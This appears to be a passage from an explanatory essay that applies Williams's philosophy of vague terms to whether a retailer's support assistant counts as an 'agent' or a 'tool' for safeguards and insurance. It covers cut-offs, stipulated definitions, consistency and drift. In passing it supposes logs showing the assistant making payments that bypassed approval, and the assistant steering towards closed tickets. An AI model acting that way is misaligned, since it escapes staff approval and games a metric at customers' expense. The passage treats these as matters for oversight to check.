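The cut-offs give different answers in the insurance example because the policy determines who pays. Together, the retailer and the insurer lose $480,000 without safeguards and $20,000 with them, whether or not the assistant counts as an agent. Judged by this combined loss, safeguards are the best choice on all five cut-offs. Williams accepts that an option that is best on every cut-off is definitely the right one. This conclusion doesn't require weights, a scoreboard or a theory of vagueness.

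The two companies can change the policy so that the insurer reimburses the safeguards whether the assistant is an agent or a tool. The retailer would then have no reason to leave them out, and the insurer would spend $20,000 and avoid any argument about whether it owes $480,000.

Before choosing a cut-off, an evaluator should look for an option that is best on every cut-off. Even when there isn't one, one option may be clearly acceptable while the other is borderline. Williams says in *Indeterminate Oughts* that a moral person will then take the clearly acceptable one. An arbitrary judgement can produce the right act, but it's better not to depend on it.

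### Adopting a cut-off by stipulation

Sometimes an institution needs a single cut-off because it has hundreds of systems to deal with, or because a law already uses the word "agent". It can then stipulate one of the admissible cut-offs. The retailer might adopt a version of the third: "For decisions about safeguards, a system is an agent if it chooses its own tools and can pay out money or change an order without approval." After that, whether the assistant is an agent for this purpose is an ordinary question of fact.

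The record should include the reason for the choice, which here is that other people's losses begin with unapproved payments and changes. It should also say what the cut-off is for, because the retailer may need a different one to decide who is responsible for losses. One party to a contract can't decide alone what a word means for the other, so the retailer should agree on the definition with its insurer before there is a claim.

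Once the retailer has drawn the line, it has to apply it to similar systems. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, follows the philosopher Ruth Chang in finding the same requirement in choices between conflicting values. Someone who owes money to an acquaintance, but whose home village urgently needs it too, may repay the loan or help the village. If they repay the loan, they are committed to doing the same when a similar conflict comes up. Williams also notes that a small bonus for one option doesn't resolve such a choice, though it would if the two options were exactly tied. Similarly, a $100 discount on safeguards leaves the retailer's five cut-offs divided three to two.

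If the retailer calls the support assistant an agent, it must say the same of a second assistant that chooses its own tools and issues $30 vouchers to hotel guests. A manager who wants to treat the second one differently has to name a relevant difference, such as a rule that staff approve every voucher. The supplier's name is not a relevant difference.

The decision shouldn't be permanent, because software changes. The next table gives some changes and what the evaluator should do about them.

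| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| The assistant gets a tool for changing delivery addresses | Keep the label and check that the safeguards cover wrong deliveries |
| It keeps notes for a year instead of a month | Repeat the tests, since old notes may change its behaviour |
| Staff start approving every refund and order change | Apply the cut-off again: the assistant is now a tool |
| Logs show payments that bypassed approval | Apply the cut-off to what the assistant can really do |
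| Safeguards become more expensive | Keep the label and recalculate the costs |

Only some of these changes affect the label, and none of them justifies moving the cut-off. To move it, the retailer needs a reason that applies to every system, such as evidence that many losses come from systems below the cut-off. It then has to reclassify the other systems as well.

### How a stipulated line fails

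Any exact line will separate systems that are almost the same. Under the retailer's definition, an assistant that can pay out $1 is an agent, while one that writes threatening letters to customers may be a tool. Calling the $1 assistant an agent is harmless if the safeguards can be lighter for smaller payments. But the letter-writing case shows that the definition is too narrow for decisions about letters. The recorded reason makes this easier to see, since customers can lose something without a payment. A line is arbitrary in a worse way if it falls outside the admissible range. For example, a company that reserved "agent" for systems that run whole departments for a century would be misusing the word.

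Drift is harder to notice. Williams models it with 99 borderline colour patches, running from almost clearly red to almost clearly not red, and 100 equally weighted places to draw the line. Someone who sees only the 91st patch has a 9% chance of calling it red. Someone who has already called the first 90 red has a 90% chance, because only ten of the lines fit those answers, and nine of the ten make the 91st patch red. Williams isn't sure that people behave this way, and some go back and change earlier answers. But the pressure to give the next patch the same label as the last one is familiar.

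A retailer that upgrades its assistant in small steps can drift in the same way. Each version is so similar to the last that it seems consistent to keep calling it a tool, and after 90 upgrades the retailer may be applying that label to a system that runs the complaints department. To prevent this, the evaluator should compare each version with the written cut-off instead of with the previous version. An evaluator who has never seen the earlier versions could also classify the current one from its profile alone.

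The most tempting mistake is to choose whichever label is convenient. Caprice alone would let the retailer always pick the cut-off that saves it money, as long as its choices were consistent. Williams added Randomize partly to exclude such fixed patterns, but customers would be unlikely to trust a company that classified its software at random. It is more practical to have someone with nothing to gain choose the cut-off before any loss occurs. The recorded reasons should make it hard for the retailer to defend calling its assistant a tool whenever safeguards are due and an agent whenever a customer wants compensation.

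A company can also claim too early that no fact would settle the matter. Outside this example, whether the assistant steers towards closed tickets is still an open factual question, and the retailer can't answer it by choosing a definition of "agent". As long as somebody can name a test that would change the label, the retailer should run it or admit that it is deciding without the evidence.
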